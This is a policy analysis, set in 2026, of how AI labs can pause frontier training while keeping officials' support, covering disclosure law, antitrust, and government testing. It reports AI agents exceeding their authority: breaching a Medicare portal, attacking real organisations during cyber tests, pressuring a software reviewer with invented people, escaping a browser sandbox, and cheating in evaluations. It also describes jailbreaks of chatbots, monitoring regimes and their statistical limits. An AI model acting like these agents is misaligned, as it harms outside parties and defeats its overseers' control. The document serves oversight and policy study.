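An official reading this would have learned that nothing an agency had already bought would stop. The announcement also explained the trigger well, naming the hack and the Astra finding separately because Astra had played no part in the hack. OpenAI had published the Preparedness Framework in 2023, so it could present the Astra measures as applying an existing rule. That leaves officials less room to bargain, since the rule was nearly three years old and not a decision made the week before.

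The conditions for resuming were weaker. OpenAI wanted better isolation of its test systems, wider monitoring and "more evidence of alignment", meaning that the model does what its developers intend. Some of this was concrete. Staff were expected to pause an activity if the monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they could not show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. But the announcement gave no test result that would allow the largest run to restart, so nobody outside could have predicted that it would restart ten days later. A security agency might reasonably ask in private what test result would be required.

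OpenAI's experience is consistent with early notice being helpful. The White House official's wording was neutral to friendly. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Lutnick interviewed Altman on stage at a G20 meeting on 2 September, where Altman called the government's review of Astra a "productive process". But it also helped that OpenAI had made significant changes to its previous model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, and had commented on the draft of the administration's review process. After the hack, Trump told reporters "We're looking at controls", so the White House was already considering something similar to a voluntary slowdown. Officials might have reacted just as calmly if they had first learned of the delay from the press.

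In mid-July, before OpenAI's pause, the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the best American ones and set off a fall in technology shares. Officials were therefore especially likely to see a pause as helping China, yet there was no visible backlash. That makes the result a little more impressive, but it doesn't show whether the briefing or the government's existing goodwill towards OpenAI was responsible. Answering that would require a similar lab, on similar terms with the government, that paused without briefing officials first. Anthropic's summer pause isn't a suitable comparison because the Pentagon was already removing its products.

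### The Medicare breach

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released to parliament. The documents date the breach to 19 June, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had earlier given the date as 18 July.

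OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past runs of the company's agents. OpenAI told Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. It emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon, during their daily check of the inbox. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about the incident nine days after the email was sent.

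The content of the email was reasonable. It explained what the model had done, said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered supporting evidence and a briefing. The problems were the address it was sent to and the delay. Australian officials were not sure what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September, and in the meantime government staff worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready.

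Albanese announced the breach himself on 24 September. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable. He also announced an inquiry that would consider whether the company could face criminal charges. But his deputy, Richard Marles, described the information as "not particularly sensitive", and the government said the agent had reached no personal data. The affair has since given the government another argument for AI safety legislation in 2027.

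Late notice explains only part of this. Australian officials were responding to a break-in, which is a more obvious grievance than a supplier's decision to slow its research, and Marles objected to the agent's behaviour as well as the company's. Australia's own agencies also lost more than a week. But a prompt phone call to the national cybersecurity coordinator would have removed two of Albanese's complaints with almost no effort. A lab planning a pause needs named contacts with phone numbers, and should confirm that each has received and understood the notice.

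OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach in Australia at least six days before its 18 August announcement, which explained the pause by citing the Hugging Face incident and Astra and did not mention the breach. The security team may still have been checking the facts, or the people writing the announcement may not have known about it. Even so, an official who accepts a lab's explanation for a pause, then reads five weeks later about another break-in the lab already knew about, will trust its next briefing less. The lab should state in its written paper whether it is investigating other incidents, even if it cannot yet describe them.

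### How briefings fail

Officials may ask the lab to delay the announcement, perhaps so they can patch their own networks first or avoid bad news before a summit. The lab can often stop the dangerous work at once and publish a few days later. Security researchers do much the same when they give a software company a fixed period to repair a flaw before they publish it. The lab should set the date itself, because agreeing to wait until officials are ready would in effect let them decide whether the public ever finds out.

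The agencies may also ask for access to the model. A warning that it can break into well-defended networks gives an intelligence agency an obvious reason to want it. The lab can let government testers examine the model in an isolated environment and still maintain the pause, but letting an agency use it on real targets would be incompatible with the pause if the lab stopped because it could not control what the model did. The lab should decide before the meeting which kinds of access it will refuse, because refusing a cabinet secretary on the spot will be harder.

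A request for secrecy is harder to handle because it can sound reasonable. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House decided not to publish its framework for reviewing new models and to share the details only with selected companies. A lab that cites such a framework to explain its pause may be unable to tell the public what standard it is trying to meet. The government can't ordinarily classify a company's own research just because the company has described it to an official, but it can classify its own staff's assessment, even one that draws on the company's evidence. So the lab should finish its public statement before the first briefing, base it only on its own findings, and give officials a copy.

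The plan may also leak. Even Altman's routine July meetings were leaked by unnamed people familiar with his plans. A leak about a pause would be more damaging, because the first report might say that an American lab had stopped training but omit that its products still worked. The best protection is to brief few people over a short period and have the announcement ready to publish within an hour of a leak. A lab could also tell each office only the part that concerns it, but officials talk to each other, and those who were told less may resent it.

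The worst outcome is that the briefing gives officials a veto over the pause, which can happen without anyone giving an order. An official says the timing is difficult and suggests another meeting, the lab agrees because it wants to seem cooperative, and the risky training run continues in the meantime. Labs are used to negotiating like this over model releases. OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration's framework may give officials up to 30 days with a model before its release. A lab that negotiates over a pause in the same way gives officials a power they did not have. If the lab stops the work before the first meeting, officials have to argue for restarting something it considers dangerous, and few will want to do that in writing.

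### When the lab is a listed company

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic announced its delay in pretraining and the shares rose 15.9 per cent. A listed lab that briefs officials before such an announcement gives them information that they, or people they talk to, could trade on for a large profit.

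Securities law restricts such disclosures when the information is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A delay to a frontier model is likely to qualify. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the business will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. An investor who believed that would want to know that the next model was at least six weeks late. In this case the prospectus had already mentioned the delay, so telling officials in advance in November would have revealed less than it might seem to. The earlier mention also makes it hard to say why the shares rose.

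The main rule on selective disclosure is Regulation FD (Fair Disclosure), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000. If a company deliberately gives material information to investment professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, it must publish the information at the same time. The rule doesn't cover government officials acting in their official role, so the lab may brief them first. The case is less clear for an official who personally owns shares. The rule makes an exception for anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential, so a lab would be wise to get that agreement in writing from everyone it briefs and to keep a list of who attended.

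The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that the ban on insider trading applies to members of Congress and federal employees who learn nonpublic information through their jobs. The lab's executives also can't trade on news of the pause before it is public, and they should stop employees who know about it from selling shares. These restrictions matter most when a pause is long and secret, which is another reason to refuse an open-ended request to keep quiet.

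None of these rules forces a company to announce a pause as soon as it decides on one. The SEC requires a Form 8-K, a report due within four business days, for a list of particular events, and postponing a training run is not on it. The list does include the loss of a major contract and a material cybersecurity incident affecting the company's own systems, either of which might accompany a pause. For a cybersecurity incident, the four days start when the company decides that the incident is material. Only the attorney general can postpone that report, by finding that it would endanger national security or public safety, so a request for silence from the Pentagon would not be enough. The company also can't mislead investors in the meantime. If it has told them that a model will arrive in the spring and repeats this after deciding on a delay, it risks a fraud case.

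Nasdaq's rules are stricter. A listed company must disclose material information promptly except in unusual circumstances. These can include a legitimate business reason for waiting, provided the company can keep the matter confidential. A leak would probably end that exception. If the company publishes during trading hours, it must also notify the exchange at least ten minutes beforehand. The simplest schedule for a listed lab is therefore to brief officials after the market closes and publish before it opens the next morning. The lab can give agencies several days if they need them, but its lawyers will want fewer people briefed to reduce the risk of a leak.

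OpenAI was still a private company in August and had more freedom. It gave one news outlet the Astra story first and briefed reporters before the 18 August announcement.

### Getting rivals to pause as well

Officials can move their support only if another lab is still working. In August, OpenAI appeared for two weeks to be pausing alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that Anthropic said on 14 August that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if the safeguards in its 186-page safety report were followed. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) revealed that Anthropic had also stopped some training, to harden its test environments and add real-time monitoring. Both labs had slowed down over similar failures. If they had announced their pauses together, neither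 would have looked like the weaker supplier to an official comparing them.

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed a scheme for this when no major lab had yet paused. Labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its lab stops certain work and notifies the other labs, which stop related work. The labs then study the danger and add safeguards, and each resumes only once it meets agreed safety thresholds. The paper considers four ways to get labs to take part: public pressure, a formal agreement among them, a single auditor who tests all their models, and a legal requirement.

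The scheme would deal well with officials steering contracts to rivals, at least among the labs that joined. It would also make the China objection stronger, since no American lab in the scheme would carry on during the pause. Officials couldn't move their contracts to another member and would have more reason to be angry, so they might turn to compulsion or to a company outside the scheme. In August that company could have been Meta, which was speeding up. A joint pause is therefore easiest to defend when it is short and applies to a specific danger that several labs have found in their own models.

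So far the labs have made a much more modest commitment, to host outside evaluators. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them access similar to that of employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported. Neither pledge commits a company to pause when the other does. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic accepts the evaluators unilaterally in its prospectus but treats the rest of Amodei's programme for slowing down as something the whole industry must do, although the company then delayed its next model by itself. The evaluators could still make coordination easier. A lab is more likely to stop if it can check that its rival has stopped, and an outsider inside each company could confirm this without either showing the other its plans. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to have had something similar in mind when he told reporters in August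 that it was time to build tools for coordinating the pace of development across labs and countries, Fortune reported.

Any firmer agreement must comply with antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a bare agreement between competitors to limit output without weighing its benefits. A promise by two labs not to train or release models above a certain capability could look very much like such an agreement. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, and held that an association can't defend such a ban by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Labs could argue that they are setting a safety standard, which courts treat more leniently, but they would be doing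 so while defending an antitrust case.

Several forms of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Labs can warn each other about a specific security flaw. They can also jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all down, since antitrust law generally protects petitions to the government. Each lab can announce its own pause and let the others decide how to respond, but the wording matters, because the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases against companies whose executives used investor calls to invite rivals to raise prices. Sharing evaluators is probably legally safe as long as they report on safety and don't pass one lab's release schedule to another.

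Labs that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge their plan. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they make a voluntary agreement for national defence purposes that the government sponsors and approves. An administration that wanted a joint pause could use this section to make one lawful fairly quickly. But labs relying on it would need officials' approval before they could stop together, so each would still have to be willing to stop alone if officials refused.

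## Putting the evidence through government testers

Even after a good briefing, officials are relying on the lab's own account of the danger, and they have reasons to discount it. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is, and a company that is behind schedule has a motive to blame safety rather than its engineers. Altman told Axios in September that "doomerism" in pursuit of power or control is "really bad", and an official may suspect Altman's own company of it.

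A government tester has no product to advertise or delay to excuse. If it finds the same danger as the lab, an official who decides not to cancel the lab's contracts can cite a finding from within government instead of a supplier's. For this to work, the tester needs access to the right version of the model and to records of what the model did, staff skilled enough to find what the lab found, and freedom to report the result to the people who decide on contracts.

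The tester needs to be independent of both the lab and its own political superiors. Officials won't trust a tester that the lab pays or can dismiss, and a tester whose superiors want faster AI development may not fairly consider a lab's reasons for stopping. American government testers are independent of the labs, but they answer to the White House.

Testers' findings also seldom prompt a visible response from companies or policymakers. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86 per cent) had drawn no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers had visibly taken up 40 of 211 adverse findings, with binding action in only one case. These figures leave out private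 responses, so the true record is probably somewhat better. A pausing lab is also asking for much less than binding action, because it has already dealt with the danger and only needs officials not to punish it for doing so.

### What CAISI's agreements provide

CAISI is the natural place to start, since the commerce secretary has made it the industry's main point of contact for testing. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, so it had terms with both of the labs that later paused. The announcement by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, outlines the process:

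1. The lab gives CAISI access to a model before the public gets it. CAISI can also test the model after release.
2. The lab frequently supplies a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model itself can do.
3. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the testing can happen in classified environments.
4. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback.
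5. CAISI shares information with the lab, which may then improve the model voluntarily.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that labs had still not released. There is therefore some precedent for a lab that pauses halfway through development to ask CAISI to test its model.

The access is good, but CAISI is small and unstable. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job of director after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. If a lab asked CAISI to check a large body of evidence during a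 six-week pause, CAISI might not have any staff free to do it.

The agreements are also meant to keep the government informed about "the state of international AI competition". So the agency that checks the danger can also help estimate how much a pause would hurt America's competitive position. CAISI has some experience with this, having examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's tester. They found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability.

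If a lab asks for an official estimate of the national lead, the result may be smaller than it hoped. UK AISI independently found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A six-week pause by the leading lab could use up 20 to 35 per cent of a lead that size, compared with 12 to 23 per cent of the lead Amodei estimates.

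### The June order and the August framework

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which created a separate review. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit.

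The 30-day period was a compromise. A draft in May would have allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order gives the commerce secretary only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and does not mention CAISI. A lab that has convinced CAISI may therefore have to start again with the NSA.

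The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. If the NSA decided that a pausing lab's model fell below its threshold, officials could treat the pause as unnecessary, and the lab would not know the threshold. Five Democratic senators asked the administration on 3 August whether developers would be able to appeal.

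Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the White House finished the detailed framework by its August deadline and went through it with companies at staff-level meetings. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Some of the contents have leaked. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* relays reports that the framework leaves out open models. It also relays Politico's report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented jointly on a draft. The companies asked to continue A/B tests, which compare two versions of a model, without government interference during development, and the White House agreed.

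That concession suggests that the framework mostly leaves development unregulated. A lab would not need the government's permission to stop a training run, but officials would have no established way to judge whether the lab was right to stop.

### The reviews of GPT-5.6 and Astra

The administration tried out this kind of review on GPT-5.6 before the framework existed. In June the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the model's initial release to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials had already previewed the model, and a source said they intervened because its capabilities were "Mythos-like". Lutnick wanted to be sure every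 relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told staff this was not how OpenAI wanted to handle releases in the long term, but he accepted it and hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

So officials will accept or even request a delay when their own review gives them a reason. None of them seems to have worried publicly that holding GPT-5.6 back would help China. But they had chosen this delay, and OpenAI wanted to release the model sooner. A lab that wants to stop when officials want it to continue is in a much weaker position. Lutnick's wish for approval from all the relevant agencies also shows how easily a voluntary test can become like a permit.

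OpenAI concluded from its own investigation that Astra had reached the company's "critical" level, after the model broke out of a web browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system in tests. OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August and promised future government testing in the same announcement, so the official review can hardly have been the reason for the restrictions. Altman confirmed in September that the administration had reviewed the model. He told Axios that the process was voluntary, but "we of course did it."

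The government has not published what it found. The review may have convinced officials that OpenAI's caution was justified, or they may have thought the company was overreacting but kept quiet because the release was only weeks away. Either way, the review is not direct evidence that a government test can protect a halt in training.

### Could a test support a halt in training?

Both reviews governed a release, so the testers had a finished model to examine and a deadline. The 30-day period in the June order is counted back from a planned release, and a lab that has stopped training may not have one planned.

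What a tester could examine depends on which work has stopped:

| Work that stops | What a tester could examine | What would remain a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The previous model and the lab's security | Whether the next model would be more dangerous |
| Reinforcement learning | Copies of the model saved before and during the run | Whether bad behaviour would get worse with more training |
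| Internal use | The model and the records of what its agents did | Whether new controls would have stopped them |
| Public release | The finished model | How outsiders would use it |

A halt in RL is the second most promising case, after a release hold. Developers save copies of a model during training, and CAISI could run the same tests on an early copy and a late one. If the late copy broke its instructions more often, officials would have direct evidence that continuing the run was dangerous. A lab could use the order's provision for models under development to ask for these tests, and CAISI's agreements cover research as well as testing before release. No lab is publicly known to have tried this.

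A pretraining delay is much harder to support with evidence because the dangerous model doesn't exist yet. When Anthropic postponed pretraining in November, a tester could have examined its current models and found that they sometimes ignored their limits, but could only have forecast whether a larger model would be worse. A tester can still check the lab's current safeguards and say whether they would be adequate for a more capable model. That claim is narrower, but an official can evaluate it.

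Anthropic's summer pause cut off one source of outside evidence supporting its caution. The pause covered outside cyber evaluations, because some of the company's models had broken into real organisations during such tests. A lab in that position could let government testers continue in an environment with no route to the internet, and pause only the evaluations with weaker isolation.

### Matching the evidence to the reason

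A government finding is useful only if it concerns the danger that made the lab pause. OpenAI distinguishes between malicious people using Astra to cause severe harm and the model causing it through unauthorised action of its own. Cyber skill makes both dangers worse. But a model can be very good at breaking into networks and never do so without an instruction, so a test of skill is weak evidence of whether the lab can control it.

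Tests of a model's skills and safeguards are well suited to a pause over misuse. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, found substantial improvement on easy, medium and hard challenges, though Astra solved none of the hardest class. For chemistry, CAISI has worked with Scale AI on a test of 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test, and that they usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

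The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, produced similar evidence without the labs' help. In the spring its investigators posed as users of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and got around the safeguards of all four. Each supplied usable information for planning an attack within 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO acknowledged running too few trials to compare the platforms. A lab holding back a release could cite the report as evidence that safeguards are weak across the industry, but the report covers only products already on sale.

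If the lab has paused because it can't control its model, evidence of this kind can backfire. An official who reads that a model is exceptionally good at finding software flaws may conclude that the government should have it and the public should not. That response is sensible if the risk is misuse, but it doesn't help with a model that exceeds its instructions, because a vetted user at the NSA would have the same problem. Semafor has argued that the real use of the White House's framework is to give the government a head start on what is coming, including offensive cyber capabilities. Officials with that aim could see an alarming test result as a reason for the lab to hurry.

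The June order calls for tests of cyber capability, so it is a poor fit for a pause over loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as continuing an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats like cyberattacks. The summer pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were largely responses to models doing things nobody had authorised. To support a pause like that, a lab needs a tester that records what models do when they could overstep their instructions.

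#### UK AISI's evidence of unauthorised behaviour

UK AISI published three results of this kind in 2026. In July it reported on cheating, which it defines as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve a task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model the White House had reviewed in June, did so in 12.6 per cent of tests. A finding that covers every model is ideal for a lab worried about losing contracts to a rival, because an official who changes supplier will still have the problem.

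The August result was more dramatic, but officials could more easily explain it away. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted simulated hacking challenges. In ten runs, agents went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, 19 times in all. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed it. The volunteer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Another independent tester reported incidents the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

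Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). If Anthropic had used this report to defend a pause, it would have given officials a reason to prefer OpenAI. The comparison is shaky, though, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind.

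A sceptical official could also blame the tester. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs it set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed there was no legitimate solution. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". UK AISI admits that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, and it can't be certain whether the agents knew they were acting in the real world. But it also found that agents misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, which is hard to blame on a faulty test.

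The September result came from a better-designed test. UK AISI put GPT-6 Astra into simulations, so no outsider was at risk, and compared it with earlier OpenAI models. Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than the earlier models did.

OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. At Astra's launch, OpenAI said the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of OpenAI's simulations, monitoring raised 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be right, because UK AISI measured one kind of attack and OpenAI measured violations across a wide range of work. An official who had only OpenAI's figures would have thought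 Astra was safer than the model before it. Outside tests are therefore valuable, but any test's results depend heavily on what the tester chooses to measure.

### How testing can fail

The most damaging outcome for the lab would be for the tester to find nothing wrong, because officials could then say that the government has checked for the danger and it isn't there. The lab's best reply is that a clean result may mean very little for rare behaviour. A model that shows no misbehaviour in 35 independent runs, the number that UK AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol, could still misbehave about 8 per cent of the time, since a model with that rate would pass all 35 runs about one time in twenty (0.92³⁵ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a rate above one in a thousand with the same confidence, the tester would need about 3,000 clean runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says that the company's own evaluations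 don't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

A lab can't use that argument indefinitely, because then no result could count against its pause. It should agree with the tester beforehand on the number of runs, the conditions, and the result that would lead it to resume. If a well-designed test then finds no problem and the lab can't explain why its own evidence differs, it should probably shorten the pause. Officials will also take its next warning more seriously if they have seen it accept an unwelcome result.

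Classification may also prevent the lab from citing a result that supports it. This is less of a problem for keeping defence contracts, because many of the officials who award them can read classified reports. But civilian agencies, contractors and investors will hear only that the lab has stopped. Before testing starts, the lab can ask CAISI for a short unclassified statement of what it tested and whether it confirmed the lab's concern. The senators who wrote in August similarly asked the administration for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

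Political control is harder to fix. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. CAISI had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings. Trump has put the director of national intelligence in charge of his new Super Intelligence Force, and its members include Emil Michael, who made the Pentagon's case for excluding Anthropic. Anthropic would have good reason to doubt that officials would leave a finding in its favour intact.

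Others think that closer ties to the White House could give CAISI more prominence and money. That could help a pausing lab, because a finding the White House has accepted would protect the lab's contracts better than one from an obscure technical office. But CAISI's tests haven't publicly produced a finding that an American lab should stop, and nobody knows what the White House would do with one.

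Finally, the lab may delay a pause while it waits for the government's verdict. Waiting is cautious when the review decides whether a model is released, but it lets a dangerous training run continue when the lab is deciding whether to halt it. As with briefings, the lab should stop first and then use the government's result to check its decision. It should also avoid promising to resume as soon as the government is satisfied, because the NSA's threshold concerns cyber skill and the lab may be waiting for evidence that the model obeys its instructions.

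### A second government, or outside evaluators

A second government would help most with the problems of secrecy and political control. UK AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI, and in 2026 it published findings that embarrassed the developers and itself. But its access to new models depends on the US government. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that in September the White House asked the two companies not to give new models to UK AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI had tested Astra before release but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

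The restriction seems to have eased. In October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that he also warned that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

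A lab that took its evidence to London against the White House's wishes would anger the officials whose support it was trying to keep. It would be safer for the lab to go to CAISI first, ask it to agree in writing that UK AISI can run the same tests, and let the British publish the results. Even then, some American officials will discount a foreign result. When the British prime minister proposed global AI standards in September, Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

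Private evaluators such as METR and Irregular don't need a government's permission, and they can see more of a lab's work than an agency usually does. But they depend on the lab. The Associated Press notes that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. In its report on Astra, Irregular thanks OpenAI for a commitment to testing that allowed such a deep evaluation. The work may be excellent, but an official who already distrusts the lab will notice that the lab granted the access. Private evaluators can also check the government's testers, and UK AISI planned to have METR review its own August incident.

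As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the NSA's assessments, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. Pentagon officials would probably trust them, but the centres depend on the Pentagon for much of their work, so they would be less useful to a lab in a dispute with it.

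If a lab halts training, its own records may matter more than any new test. After its models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic searched its transcripts for similar cases and had Claude review 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found four incidents it already knew about and nothing else as severe. No government tester has run anything on that scale, but officials have little reason to accept a company's search of its own files using its own model. An evaluator working inside the company could check Claude's judgements by hand on a random sample of the transcripts and give CAISI the error rate.

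## Presenting the halt as protection against adversaries

Even if a government test convinces officials that a model is dangerous, they may still wonder whether the pause helps China. A lab can address that worry by arguing that the pause keeps foreign rivals from getting something valuable. Officials who see AI as a race already think about spies, so the lab doesn't first have to persuade them that AI could escape human control. But a foreign rival could benefit from an American model in several ways, and a pause that guards against one may be useless against another.

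### What an adversary could gain

Theft is the most straightforward danger. A foreign state that copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and can remove the safeguards. Delaying pretraining helps because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet. Restricting internal use may also help, since each extra employee and server with access gives a spy another way to reach the weights. Holding back a public release helps much less, because customers of a hosted model never receive the weights. No pause protects the models the lab has already trained. A pause over theft should end when the lab's security meets a standard it set beforehand. For example, the lab might resume once a skilled outside team, given several weeks and some help from an insider, has tried and failed to steal the weights.

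Foreign developers can also copy an American lab's capabilities more slowly, through distillation. When the lab releases a better model, they can send it millions of questions and train their own models to imitate the answers. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Anthropic disclosed in February about 16 million exchanges by Chinese labs. Roughly 13 million were by MiniMax, which mainly wanted coding skills. ChinaTalk also reports that a campaign by Alibaba in September ran to 151 million exchanges.

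A pause on releases fits this danger, since outsiders can't learn from a model they can't query. The pause should end when the lab's defences work well enough, and both leading labs claim large gains. They now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 per cent to less than 1 per cent. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Resellers offer Chinese customers access to Claude through overseas proxies, and a developer who runs a coding agent can still see every action it takes. A lab that waited until distillation was impossible would never release anything, so the pause needs a more modest goal, such as a head start of a few months.

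A lab might also argue that an enemy could exploit a model its makers don't fully control. An agent that strays from its instructions might obey a command that a foreign intelligence service had planted on a web page, or break into a network and leave it open for the next intruder. This risk would justify stopping reinforcement learning and internal use, which is roughly what OpenAI did in the summer because of Astra's cyber skills and the Hugging Face attack. The pause should end when tests show that the model stays within its limits and that monitoring catches it when it doesn't. Reaching that point may take much longer than securing a computing cluster.

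Mentioning an adversary adds little to this last claim, though. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei's September essay considered a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable. He thought that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster whether or not China took advantage of it.

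### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Anthropic's decision to move the start of pretraining from November to January is a good test of the adversary argument because Amodei gave his reasons at length. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which he explains the delay. Its main purpose was to gain time to improve the next generation of models' alignment and the security guarding their weights, since the company had decided that both needed to be better than it could then provide. Amodei said that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

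According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that smaller-scale research was continuing during the delay. He said it would make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

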